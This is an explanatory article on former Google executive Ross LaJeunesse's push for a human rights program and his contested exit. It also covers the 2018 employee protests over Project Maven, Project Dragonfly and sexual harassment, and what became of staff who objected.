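# Ross LaJeunesse's break with Google and the employee dissent of 2018–2020

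## Why did Ross LaJeunesse leave Google?

Ross LaJeunesse, an American lawyer, worked at Google for 11 years and left in the spring of 2019. His last role was global head of international relations, running a team that dealt with foreign governments and human rights groups. On 2 January 2020, in an essay on the blogging site Medium and an interview with The Washington Post, he said that Google had pushed him out after he spent two years asking it to set up a formal human rights program. Google disputes this and says he left because of a reorganisation of its policy staff.

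His case was one of several disputes at Google between 2018 and 2020 over what the company built and for whom. Employees protested against Project Maven and Project Dragonfly. Maven, begun in 2017, was a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, with Google as a contractor. Dragonfly was Google's secret plan for a censored search app for China, which became public in August 2018. LaJeunesse held a senior post and worked through memos and meetings instead of protest, so his case bears on whether an *internal check* can work quietly. Here, an internal check means any person, rule or body inside a company that can delay, change or stop a product or contract on ethical or legal grounds. LaJeunesse was one himself for some years, at least on China.

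### Google in China, 2006–2010

Google launched Google.cn, a search site for mainland China, in January 2006 and agreed to remove results that Chinese regulations prohibited. *Google in China* (McLaughlin, 2006) gave the company's reasons. The main Google site was down for Chinese users about a tenth of the time and slow the rest of the time, and Google News never worked there. McLaughlin conceded that filtering results compromised the company's mission, but argued that offering no usable search to a fifth of the world's population compromised it more. Google promised to tell users when it had removed results, and kept Gmail out of the Chinese site until it could protect people's private messages. The company's motto, "Don't be evil", made the decision easy for critics to attack.

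In mid-December 2009 Google detected an intrusion into its systems from China. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the attackers stole intellectual property, and one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They got into two accounts and saw only account details and subject lines. Separately, the investigation found that outsiders had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of campaigners for human rights in China, based in the United States, China and Europe, probably through phishing or malware on their computers. Google announced that it would stop censoring results on Google.cn. Chinese officials replied that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement, and in March 2010 Google began sending visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored site in Hong Kong (Google, 2010).

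The Washington Times (2020) reported that LaJeunesse joined Google in 2008 after working as an aide to Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California. The Post's interview with him, which the NZ Herald reprinted, gives the fullest account of what he did next. Google sent him to Hong Kong in January 2010 as its first head of policy in Asia, and for months he travelled to Beijing every week to negotiate with the government. William Fitzgerald, who worked for him there, told the Post that Google's leaders depended on LaJeunesse through two and a half years of the most fraught relationship the company had ever had. LaJeunesse remembered a tense call in which he pressed two senior lawyers, David Drummond and Kent Walker, on the safety of staff in China. He said Drummond answered heatedly, but Walker rang him that evening to say he was doing the right thing.

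Within a year of the 2010 decision, LaJeunesse said, the Maps team came to him about launching in China, and a new plan for a return seemed to appear every year after that. Much of the pressure came from the business behind Android, Google's mobile operating system. Google gives the software away and makes money by running the app store and requiring phone makers to put apps such as Search on the home screen. In China it could do neither without accepting censorship and handing over user data. LaJeunesse stepped in when a plan worried him, as he did with Project Sidewinder, an app store for Android phones in China. His influence seems to have come from his standing as the company's China expert.

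### Why he wanted a program

By 2017 he no longer trusted that standing to be enough. According to ITPro's *Former Google exec rails against firm over human rights policies*, LaJeunesse saw a turning point in 2015, when Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, stepped back and Sundar Pichai became chief executive. He told the Post that he had heard of Dragonfly before it had a code name and had warned that the Chinese government would expect access to user data. In 2017 he noticed that the work was going ahead anyway. The Intercept (2018) independently reported that Dragonfly had been under way since the spring of 2017, which fits his dates, and that it had involved about 300 employees, most of them full time.

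Google's cloud-computing division worried LaJeunesse for a different reason. Its executives openly wanted to hire their own policy team, he wrote, and he believed that this would take their contracts out of his team's reach. Google was moving into new businesses and into countries with weak courts faster than a few advisers could follow. A standing program would not depend on which advisers were present when a decision came up. He told the Post that he could not be certain that he or his deputies would be there, or that anyone would heed them if they were.

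His model was a set of privacy reforms Google had made in 2010. That year the company admitted that its Street View cars had also been collecting data from unencrypted WiFi networks, including some entire emails and passwords. In October, Google (2010) announced that it had appointed Alma Whitten as director of privacy, with authority across both engineering and product management, and that it would expand training. It also required every engineering project leader to keep a privacy design document recording how the project handled user data, which managers and an independent internal audit team would review regularly.

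LaJeunesse wanted Google to commit publicly to the principles of the UN's declaration on human rights, according to Silicon Republic's *Google exec claims he was pushed out for raising human rights concerns* (2020). He also wanted the company to carry out human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a product or deal could harm people's rights, for product launches and entries into new markets. A team drawn from supply chain, policy, and ethics and compliance would coordinate the assessments across the company and prioritize the risks.

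The public commitment mattered most to him because, he told the Post, it would let his side point out in discussions such as the one over Dragonfly that Google would be "raked over the coals" if it broke its word. He also wanted the promise to refer to established legal standards, which a company cannot rewrite. Ethics, by contrast, are subjective and depend on the company, Brett Solomon of the digital rights group Access Now told the Post.

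### Two years without a refusal

LaJeunesse took the idea to Walker in June 2017. Walker, Google's chief lawyer, was by then also in charge of policy. 9to5Google reported that the company had decided that year to run its policy team from headquarters under him after the previous head, Caroline Atkinson, stepped down. LaJeunesse appealed partly to Google's self-interest, arguing that companies such as Yahoo had set up human rights programs only after a disaster and that Google could act before one. It could also take credit for work it was already doing, such as its part in founding the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, nonprofits and academics that spot-checks how its members handle human rights.

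The comparison with privacy had a weakness. Google tightened its privacy rules after a public scandal, while regulators in several countries were inspecting the data its cars had gathered. LaJeunesse was asking for a similar system when there had been no scandal and no regulator was asking questions.

He said he could tell from Walker's face that the full plan would not be accepted, so he cut it down to a "narrative" about human rights, keeping the public commitment to legal standards. He then put this into a formal memo. Walker replied that same month in an email to several executives, writing that handling each issue on its merits inside the product teams would feel "more grounded and authentic" and better suit "Sundar's product focus".

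Walker's position is partly reasonable, because the people who build a product know it best and may ignore a central office that sends them forms. But under his arrangement, the team building a censored search engine would also judge whether to build it. Google's own privacy reform had avoided this problem by having project leaders write the design document and auditors from outside the project check it.

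LaJeunesse said that when he came back, Walker's objection had changed to a worry that a formal commitment to human rights could increase Google's legal liability. LaJeunesse's side obtained an opinion from outside experts, who by his account confirmed that the fear was unfounded. LaJeunesse valued a public promise because breaking it would hurt the company. Even if the experts were right about the law, that same consequence gives a chief lawyer good reason to be wary of such a promise.

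Maven and Dragonfly then brought Google a good deal of bad press. LaJeunesse reworded the proposal in terms he thought senior executives would accept. He sent deputies to meetings about a planned AI ethics council instead of going himself, hoping the advice would be better received from someone else. Walker never vetoed the project, but LaJeunesse told the Post it was "like quicksand." By his account, new reservations kept coming, down to which company blog should carry the statement.

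The Post based its account of Walker's resistance on interviews with LaJeunesse and on emails and documents that its reporters viewed, and it quoted the June 2017 email directly. There is therefore strong evidence that LaJeunesse made a proposal and that Walker preferred to leave human rights to product teams. The liability objection, Walker's expression and most of the later exchanges rest on what LaJeunesse said, and Walker declined to comment. LaJeunesse's two public versions also differ a little. In his essay he wrote that executives found an excuse to say no each time, while in the interview he described delays without an actual refusal. The interview is more precise, and it describes a harder position, because without a refusal LaJeunesse had no decision to appeal to someone higher up or resign over.

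Google answered that it already had what he was asking for, or near enough. It told the Post that it conducted human rights impact assessments across its products and services, and that the AI Principles it published in June 2018 guided its decisions. It also confirmed that it had no equivalent of the human rights directors whom Facebook and Twitter had hired, and relied on cooperation between teams. So the disagreement was less about whether anyone at Google studied human rights risks than about whether anyone was in charge of it. (Google today describes a central function called the Human Rights Program, in Google's *Human Rights* page.)

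### Beijing and Saudi Arabia

Two ventures show what LaJeunesse meant about not being in the room. On 13 December 2017 Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing. In *Opening the Google AI China Center*, Li (2017) described it as a centre for basic research that would publish its work and sponsor conferences, and argued that AI and its benefits have no borders. LaJeunesse was head of international relations and had spent years negotiating with Beijing, yet he wrote that the decision took him completely by surprise. If he was right, his worry about being bypassed was well founded by the end of 2017.

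He objected that government, industry and universities are not separate in China, so research shared with one would reach the others. MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018), published the following month, called the centre Google's most significant move into China since 2010 and warned that the same technologies would both save lives and strengthen the world's most sophisticated surveillance state. These concerns do not establish that the centre did any harm. Google later added a note to its announcement saying that the centre was small, that the company had disbanded it after two years, and that Google does no AI research in China.

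The Saudi case lasted longer. LaJeunesse said that Google Cloud was pursuing deals to host data and services for the Saudi government, and that executives competing with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon for cloud revenue had little patience for debating principles first. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, quoted him as saying that Google now valued hosting Saudi government applications such as Absher, which he said let men track and control the movements of female relatives.

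The public record supports his claim that Google was seeking business in Saudi Arabia, but it doesn't show what he argued internally. Fortune (2020) reported that the state oil company Aramco announced a preliminary agreement with Google in 2018. Months later, after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, a columnist and critic of the Saudi government, Diane Greene, who then ran Google Cloud, pulled out of a Saudi investment summit. But according to Data Center Dynamics, the negotiations continued, and in December 2020 Google agreed to run a cloud region in the kingdom, with a reseller that Aramco sponsors. In October 2024, Google Cloud (2024) and the Saudi sovereign wealth fund announced an AI hub near Dammam.

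### The exit, from both sides

In February 2019 Google told LaJeunesse that it was eliminating his job. That month, Axios' *Scoop* (2019) reported that Karan Bhatia, whom Google had hired the year before to lead policy worldwide, had told staff in an email that he was restructuring the whole operation. Axios called the shake-up long planned. This supports Google's statement that the reorganisation was widely reported and affected many people.

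Google added that the reorganisation had nothing to do with individual performance, and that LaJeunesse's old role did not fit a structure divided into regions and products. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because the same Axios story described an enlarged central group for issues that cut across regions and products, such as privacy and antitrust. Google could have put human rights there too. Even a genuine reorganisation can give managers a convenient way to remove someone.

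The two sides also describe the job offer differently. Google said that it offered LaJeunesse a new position "at the exact same level and compensation" and that he turned it down. Business Insider's *Former Google exec says he was 'sidelined'* therefore noted that Google did not fire him. LaJeunesse had been running a team of 23 people on subjects from election safety in Latin America to competition with Russia and China over the future of the internet. The new position, foreign policy institutions leader, looked to him like a glorified lobbyist's job. Both accounts can be true, because the new job could have matched his old level and pay without giving him a team or any say over products.

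LaJeunesse claimed that Google first told him it had no job for him, although the policy team had 90 openings, according to The Daily Beast's *Former Google Exec*. He said that only after he hired a lawyer did Google offer him "a small role in exchange for my acquiescence and silence", in an NBC News passage that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Former employee accuses Google of not taking human rights seriously* (2020). He left without signing a nondisclosure agreement so that he could talk. Google's published statement covers the level and pay of the offer but not the order of events. His word is the only evidence for that order and for his claim that the offer was in exchange for his silence.

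LaJeunesse believed that Google had targeted him for his work on diversity as well as for the human rights program. LaJeunesse, who is gay, said he had complained to human resources about senior colleagues who bullied and screamed at young women, and about a diversity exercise that sorted staff into rooms with crude labels. He wrote that a senior HR director accidentally copied him on an email telling a colleague to "do some digging" on him because he raised such concerns a lot. If the email exists as he described it, it is evidence of hostility towards him over complaints about the workplace, not about China.

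The date of his departure is slightly uncertain, though this doesn't affect the dispute. The Post, Business Insider and The Daily Beast give April 2019, while the Washington Times and the Bay Area Reporter give May. Maine Public says he left three months after the February notice, which also suggests May.

Bhatia's motive remains unproven, but the reorganisation removed the executive who had been arguing for a human rights program. According to the Post, it also reassigned two members of his team who worked on human rights. In 2017 LaJeunesse had worried that the company's restraint depended on particular people, and by the middle of 2019 those people had left or were doing other work.

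### A candidate's story

LaJeunesse gave this account while running for office. Two weeks after leaving Google, he moved back to Maine, where he had not lived for decades, and in November 2019 he entered the Democratic primary to challenge Senator Susan Collins. At first he said little about Google, apart from a line on his campaign website saying that the company had tried to buy his silence. He gave the detailed account in January. South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google executive running for office criticises company*, an Agence France-Presse story, reported that Google noted his remarks came during an election campaign. The company's statement wished him "all the best with his political ambitions".

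The suspicion is partly fair, because a candidate with little money and a better-known rival gains from a story about giving up a career on principle. But the emails and documents behind the core of his account date from his time at Google, and Walker wrote the most important one more than two years before the campaign began. The campaign is a better reason for caution about the parts that rest on his memory, particularly the motives he attributed to other people.

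LaJeunesse's Senate campaign did not get far. At the end of 2019 he had about $376,000, while Sara Gideon, the front-runner, had $2.77 million, according to Roll Call's *Maine Senate candidate has big overhaul plan for Big Tech* (2020). He withdrew in March 2020, saying that the coronavirus had made campaigning impossible, and endorsed Gideon (Bangor Daily News, 2020).

His time at Google had changed his mind about who should restrain technology companies. In 2012, while still working there, he told a panel at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that the internet owed its success to private companies and users, not governments. By 2020 he thought that companies could not regulate themselves. His ten-point plan included legal protection for technology workers who disclose conduct that is illegal and unethical or that threatens users' rights. It also included a special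 unit at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to review their claims, which would have let employees like him take complaints outside the company.

LaJeunesse cited Dragonfly, Google's secret project to launch search in China, as evidence for regulation. "Government regulation is the answer," he told The New Yorker, because the project was dead the minute Pichai had to testify about it. That is roughly what happened. Pichai told Congress in late 2018 that Google had no plans "right now" to launch search in China, and in July 2019 the company testified that it had terminated the project, though it did not rule out a later return. But Congress could ask about the secret project only because news of it had leaked, and more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter criticising the secrecy.

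## What did the employee protests of 2018 achieve?

Google employees held three large protests in 2018. They protested against Project Maven in the spring and Project Dragonfly from August, and on 1 November they walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. After these protests, Google let the Maven contract lapse, shelved Dragonfly, and dropped a rule that had kept harassment claims out of court. But it gave staff no formal say in what the company built, although they had asked for one in the first Dragonfly letter and at the walkout.

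### Project Maven

Google won its part of Maven in September 2017 and tried to conceal the work behind a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public in March 2018. Google replied that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", as Global News reported. The software helped analysts pick out objects in drone footage and did not fire weapons itself. But Google left out that the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology to help it aim bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

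Employees then wrote to Pichai, asking him to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (The Washington Times, 2018). More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed by 4 April (Shane and Wakabayashi, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, 2018). Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended the deal at a company-wide meeting. A spokesman said that most people had signed before Google had a chance to explain the work (New York Times extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*). But the letter kept gaining signatures and had more than 4,000 by June (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018).

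On 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would expire in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". She said the backlash had been terrible for the company and Google would not choose to pursue the project now, according to the Gizmodo report in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

Google did not cancel Maven, and its engineers worked on it for another nine months. The company did not promise to refuse other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth billions of dollars. The AI Principles, which Google published later that month, were narrower than the ban on warfare technology that employees had asked for. Even so, Google gave up a potentially large contract. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, but The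 Intercept found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) notes that Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October.

### Project Dragonfly

When The Intercept disclosed Dragonfly in early August, Google told reporters that it did not comment on speculation. Staff waited two weeks for a company-wide meeting where they could ask about it. By then employees were circulating a letter, which BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company's Secret, Censored Search Engine* reproduces in full.

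More than 1,400 people signed. They did not ask Google to cancel Dragonfly. Their complaint was that employees lacked the information to make ethical choices about their own work, and that managers had pressed on with Dragonfly in secret even with the AI Principles in place. They made four demands:

- an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees
- ombudspeople whom staff would help to choose
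- a plan for telling employees what they were building
- ethical assessments of disputed projects, starting with Dragonfly, Maven and a security feature for Google's cloud, which the company would publish internally

The two employees who sent out the letter called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and said it "assumes employees know about a project to begin with". They wanted a standing review because they could not rely on leaks to reveal every project. LaJeunesse had reached much the same view from a senior post, and wanted a standing program because advisers could not be in every meeting.

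Google told human rights organisations that it could not answer questions about reports based on "leaks", according to Human Rights Watch (2018). Pichai later said publicly that the plans for Dragonfly were "very early", but that tests showed Google could serve "well over 99 percent" of searches in China, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Employees urge Google to drop Chinese 'Dragonfly' project over human rights concerns* (2018).

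The organisers had kept their protest inside the company because they thought private negotiation was more likely to work, but they changed their minds when executives kept refusing to answer questions, according to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018). On 27 November, eleven employees published a letter under their own names, timed to coincide with Amnesty International protests in eight cities. This time they demanded that Google cancel Dragonfly. A day later, 445 people had signed. Google repeated that its work on search in China was exploratory and that it was "not close to launching", according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product*.

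### The walkout

Between the two Dragonfly letters, employees also protested Google's handling of sexual misconduct accusations. In late October, The New York Times reported that Google had paid $90 million to Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, who left after an accusation that he denied. Google had also given large payouts to other executives facing accusations. On 1 November, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out, by Belfield's count. The Times report set off the walkout, according to *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024).

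The organisers wanted Google to put an employee representative on its board and to end forced arbitration in cases of harassment and discrimination. Forced arbitration is a contract term that sends employees' legal claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. By the end of November Google had given it up for sexual misconduct cases, though Gizmodo noted that the company had not met every demand. Google later ended the practice more widely, but only for full-time workers, according to Belfield, so the contractors who had walked out with them gained less.

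Ending arbitration let staff sue Google over how it had treated them, but the company did not put an employee on the board. A board member chosen by employees would have been a kind of internal check, because they could have asked about secret projects before a newspaper found out.

### How many people took part?

The Intercept put Google's workforce at 88,000 in November 2018. The company was growing, so the workforce percentages based on that figure are slightly too low for earlier in the year.

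| Protest | People | Share of 88,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, early April | 3,100 | 3.5% |
| Maven letter, by June | 4,000 | 4.5% |
| First Dragonfly letter, August | 1,400 | 1.6% |
| Walkout, 1 November | 20,000 | up to 23% |
| Public Dragonfly letter, 28 November | 445 | 0.5% |

The walkout share is an upper limit because the 20,000 participants included contractors, whom the workforce figure probably excludes. The other counts are also uncertain. For example, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list 5,000 signatures for the Maven letter.

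At least these shares of employees objected strongly enough to act, but the figures are a poor guide to what everyone else thought. Someone who did not sign may have supported Maven, had no opinion, never seen the letter or worried about their job. Many people signed the August letter anonymously, while everyone who signed in November did so in public, so the fall from 1,400 signatures to 445 does not mean that opposition to Dragonfly had shrunk. The signers' seniority also matters. Two directors, 36 managers and 70 senior engineers made up about a quarter of the 445.

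Bigger protests did not win bigger concessions either. About 14 times as many people joined the walkout as signed the August letter, but neither protest won staff a formal role in decisions.

### Why did Dragonfly stop?

Google requires legal, privacy and security staff to review every new product before launch. In January 2017 it gave the privacy review of Dragonfly to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked at the company for 14 years. Zunger said in The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. The reviewers planned to check whether the system would be safe from state hackers and whether users would control their own data. By Zunger's account, Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

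The privacy and security teams, six to eight people, continued their work. In a report of more than a dozen pages, Zunger and his colleagues concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to work as part of its system of policing and surveillance. They also concluded that Google would find it hard or impossible to fight demands for data in court, or even to tell users about them. Zunger meant to present the report to Pichai, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. It took place in late June 2017, but nobody told him or the security team about it. Zunger left Google for a start-up, and said he would probably have resigned over Dragonfly otherwise.

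That same month, Walker replied to LaJeunesse's memo that he preferred to leave human rights to the product teams. A leader of Dragonfly's product team was trying to keep the reviewers out.

Three other people who worked on the project backed Zunger's account. Caesar Sengupta, another executive, denied it on Twitter, writing that there was "no sidelining of privacy and security". He did not mention that he had a leading role on Dragonfly, according to *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (2018).

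The privacy team had more success a year later, in a dispute over 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008. The site passed its users' searches on to Baidu, China's most popular search engine, apparently after storing them for Google. Dragonfly engineers extracted large sets of these searches. They looked at which websites Google would return for a sample of them, then used a tool called BeaconTower to check which of those sites China's internet filter blocked. They built the resulting blacklist of thousands of sites into the prototype so that its results would omit them.

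Under Google's rules, privacy staff should have reviewed this use of people's searches. They learned of it only in August 2018, when The Intercept reported it, and they confronted the executives in charge. After a series of discussions, managers told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers had to switch to Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were too different to help them tune results for users in China. Managers then moved several groups of engineers to work on other countries. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* cites two people familiar with the plans, who said that this had effectively ended the project.

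This is the best evidence that an internal check helped to stop Dragonfly, but it depends on anonymous sources, and Google did not respond to The Intercept. The check also needed outside help, since the privacy team could not complain about data it did not know existed. Losing the data did not have to end the project, because executives could have put 265.com through a proper review and asked for access again. They had overridden privacy objections in 2017, when the project was secret, but by the autumn of 2018 another fight with the privacy team would probably have leaked too.

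The project may also have been in trouble before the protests. In mid-December Sengupta told the Dragonfly team in a confidential message that there were no plans to launch. He reminded them that managers had said in July, before the leak, that they "did not feel we could make much progress right now", according to The Intercept (2019). Sengupta had a reason to play down the scandal, but the team could check his account against their own memories of July.

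At a meeting that same month, Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, had told engineers to get the product ready to deploy quickly. These accounts are compatible, because the engineers could finish the product and still have no release date. Google needed Beijing's approval to launch, and managers had told staff that the main obstacle was the US trade war with China, which had slowed the talks. Dragonfly might therefore have missed its planned launch in early 2019 even if nobody had protested.

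Outside pressure gave Google more reason to wait. Fourteen human rights groups condemned the plan in August, a bipartisan group of senators called it "deeply troubling", and Vice President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it. The employees' letters added to this pressure. Human Rights Watch cited the August letter as evidence that some staff found Google's ethical safeguards inadequate, and rights groups endorsed the November letter in Citizen Lab's *Open Letter*. This may have been the letters' main effect, because executives made no public concession in reply to either.

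LaJeunesse thought the project died the minute Pichai had to testify about it, but the timing only partly fits. Pichai appeared before Congress on 11 December, and Sengupta sent his message within days. However, the dispute over the search data began in August, and managers had probably started moving engineers before the hearing. It seems more likely that the project was already stuck and Google gave up on it at the time of the hearing.

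The leak probably mattered most, because the privacy complaint, the letters and the questions in Congress all followed from it. Talks with Beijing had stalled, so Google lost little by stopping.

Many employees did not believe work on Dragonfly had stopped. A group of them searched Google's internal systems and counted about 500 changes to the project's code in December and more than 400 over January and February. About 100 people were still on its budget. Other Google sources told The Intercept that the changes could be from engineers finishing old work, and one still believed the project was dead.

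In March 2019 Google told The Verge that nobody was working on search for China. The company first used a stronger word publicly that July, when Bhatia, its policy chief, said in Senate testimony that "we have terminated that", according to the transcript from Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). Google said this was nothing new, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate...*.

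### Did scarce talent give staff power?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2020 that AI workers had won concessions partly because companies could not easily replace them. He used a standard idea of bargaining power, in which each side's strength depends on how much it can harm the other by refusing to agree and how much harm it can withstand itself. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and the high salaries suggested a shortage.

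Belfield considered five factors that labour economists use to predict whether workers will succeed, and judged that four favoured AI staff. Their employers sold products that needed constant upkeep and depended on public goodwill. The work needed rare skills, demand for those skills exceeded supply, and staff were fairly willing to act together. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, favoured management, because few tech workers had unions and many had signed nondisclosure agreements. He also warned that universities were training more specialists, which could weaken the workers' position unless demand grew as fast.

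His argument fits a case from June 2018 well, when nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates sensitive data from other networks and would have helped Google win military contracts. They were about one in 10,000 of the workforce, so any leverage they had came from their skills and standing rather than their numbers.

The big protests are harder to explain this way. Most people who signed the Maven letter cannot have been working on Maven, and the walkout was about harassment and included contractors, many of whom were easier to replace. When Greene explained the Maven decision, she talked about the backlash, which could mean angry engineers, bad press or both. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan describe another reason companies make concessions, which is that managers act when a problem threatens the company's reputation enough to hurt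 profits. In 2018 Google faced a shortage of AI talent and a wave of bad publicity at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from its concessions which mattered more.

A larger set of cases could help to separate the two, but the best one available gives no success rate. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan documented 25 collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020, ten of them against specific company contracts, but did not systematically record which ones succeeded. They also relied mainly on English-language news, which probably misses disputes that managers settled quietly or that fizzled out.

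Their study is more useful for explaining why workers protest. They found that AI workers tend to act together when other ways of influencing a decision are closed or have failed. The Dragonfly protest followed that pattern. Executives sidestepped a privacy review, and employees then wrote an internal letter and later a public one.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose on classified networks. An open letter against the deal gathered about 1,000 signatures, but Google kept the agreement (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers. Her account fits Belfield's view that staff lose power when companies need them less.

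She also said that Google had learned from Maven and shut down the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that had made organising easier. This made it harder for employees to find each other and use their scarce skills as leverage. Threatening to leave had also become a weaker protest because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

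## What happened to other staff who objected?

Most of the thousands of employees who protested in 2018 kept their jobs, but many of those who became known by name did not stay long. Some resigned in protest, and Google dismissed others. A few, like LaJeunesse, disagree with Google about whether they left or were pushed out. As far as is publicly known, only the dismissals of late 2019 led a government agency to bring a formal complaint, and Google settled that case before a judge ruled.

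### The Maven resignations

About a dozen employees resigned over Project Maven in the spring of 2018, according to a Gizmodo report summarised in Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018). Some had ethical objections and others complained that Google was not open about the work. One told Gizmodo of being "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. Another, quoted in Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018), could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith and wondered "then why am I still here?" Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its record on diversity also contributed to the resignations, according to Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military*.

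Google replied that the contract was only a test and covered unclassified images. About two weeks after the resignations became public, Greene told staff that the company would not renew it. The letter and the press coverage had come before the resignations, so the timing alone doesn't show that the people who quit changed the decision. Losing a dozen employees does little harm to a company of Google's size unless they are very hard to replace, and outsiders can't judge that because most of them stayed anonymous. The resignations may have mattered more as news, because they showed that some employees would give up a Google salary over the contract.

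### Jack Poulson

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, left over Dragonfly in August 2018. He had taught mathematics at Stanford and had worked since 2016 on making Google's search more accurate across languages. He had no part in Dragonfly and learned of it from the news, but Google could have used his work in it without his knowledge, according to The Intercept (2018).

Poulson spent a month asking questions. In an essay for The Intercept, he recalled that an employee who had secretly worked on the project wrote on an internal forum that it was "just as bad as the leak mentions". Poulson began asking his team and managers for an official response. Other employees searched Google's source code, most of which any engineer could read. They found a blacklist that included "human rights" and "Nobel prize", code to show air quality data only from an unnamed source in Beijing, and a link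 between searches and users' phone numbers.

Poulson worked from Toronto and was cut off from the organised protest. When the company-wide meeting ended without a real answer, he gave two weeks' notice in a six-page document, which he sent to his manager and the rest of the company. He argued that Dragonfly broke the AI Principles, in which Google had promised two months earlier not to design or deploy technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Quitting Over The Company’s Secretive China Search Project*, he said Google's defence that the project was only exploratory failed because the promise covered design as well as deployment. He also warned that other governments would point to China and demand the same treatment, and he called on executives to answer the demands employees had made in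 August.

The document led to meetings with increasingly senior managers. On his second-to-last evening he met Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, who reported to Pichai. According to Poulson, Dean argued that Google would censor only a small number of searches, and that Chinese surveillance was comparable to the secret warrants that US authorities obtain under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

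Pichai later made the first argument in public, with his figure of "well over 99 percent". Poulson answered that the censored searches were the ones about politics and human rights, so their share of all searches is a poor measure of the harm. Dean's second argument was fair, since American companies also hand over data in secret under warrants. But a US court issues those warrants, whereas Zunger's privacy team had doubted that Google could contest Chinese demands in court.

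Poulson had meant to keep his objections inside the company. In his exit interview, he was told that Google could forgive his politics "as long as you don't do something unforgivable, like speaking to the press", according to *Jack Poulson*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He has given two reasons for speaking out anyway. He told BuzzFeed News that Google had ignored a letter from 14 human rights groups, and in his essay he cited an interview in which John Hennessy, chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, said there was censorship virtually everywhere.

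In late September, two days before a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, Poulson wrote to its members. He said that the prototype would let a Chinese partner company look up a person's searches by phone number, and described "a catastrophic failure of the internal privacy review process". Anonymous sources explained the second claim in The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018). Privacy reviewers had approved parts of the code after hearing that it involved no user data. After the leak they found that it did, and felt that the Dragonfly team had deliberately misled them. In Zunger's case, executives had kept the reviewers out of a meeting, but if these sources were right, the reviewers here approved the code on false information, so nobody had to overrule them.

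At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz pressed Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, about the project, and Enright replied that he was "not clear on the contours" of it. Poulson's letter went into the official record. Colleagues had urged Poulson to stay and see whether Google would change course, but he thought he would have no influence once the company had decided to launch. Resigning got Dean, and then senators, to listen to him for the first time.

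Few employees resigned over Dragonfly. Poulson believed about five had, while a list circulated inside Google in September named seven, most of them software engineers. In 2019 he founded Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that studies technology companies' government contracts. According to AIWI, he found in federal records that Amazon and Microsoft had won $50 million in military contracts when Google pulled out of Maven. When staff stop their company from taking a contract, the work may simply go to a competitor.

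### After the walkout

Liz Fong-Jones, a developer advocate at Google Cloud, had challenged the company over sexual harassment and controversial projects. She resigned in January 2019 and joined the start-up Honeycomb.io, Axios reported. She criticised the lack of leadership in Google's response to the walkout's demands, according to Packt, and saw no way to stay without burning out.

Two of the walkout's organisers said that Google had punished them. Claire Stapleton, who worked in marketing at YouTube, had started the protest with an email to an internal list for women, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019). Meredith Whittaker ran a research group at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In April 2019 they set out their complaints in an internal letter, which Kowitt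 made public in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (2019).

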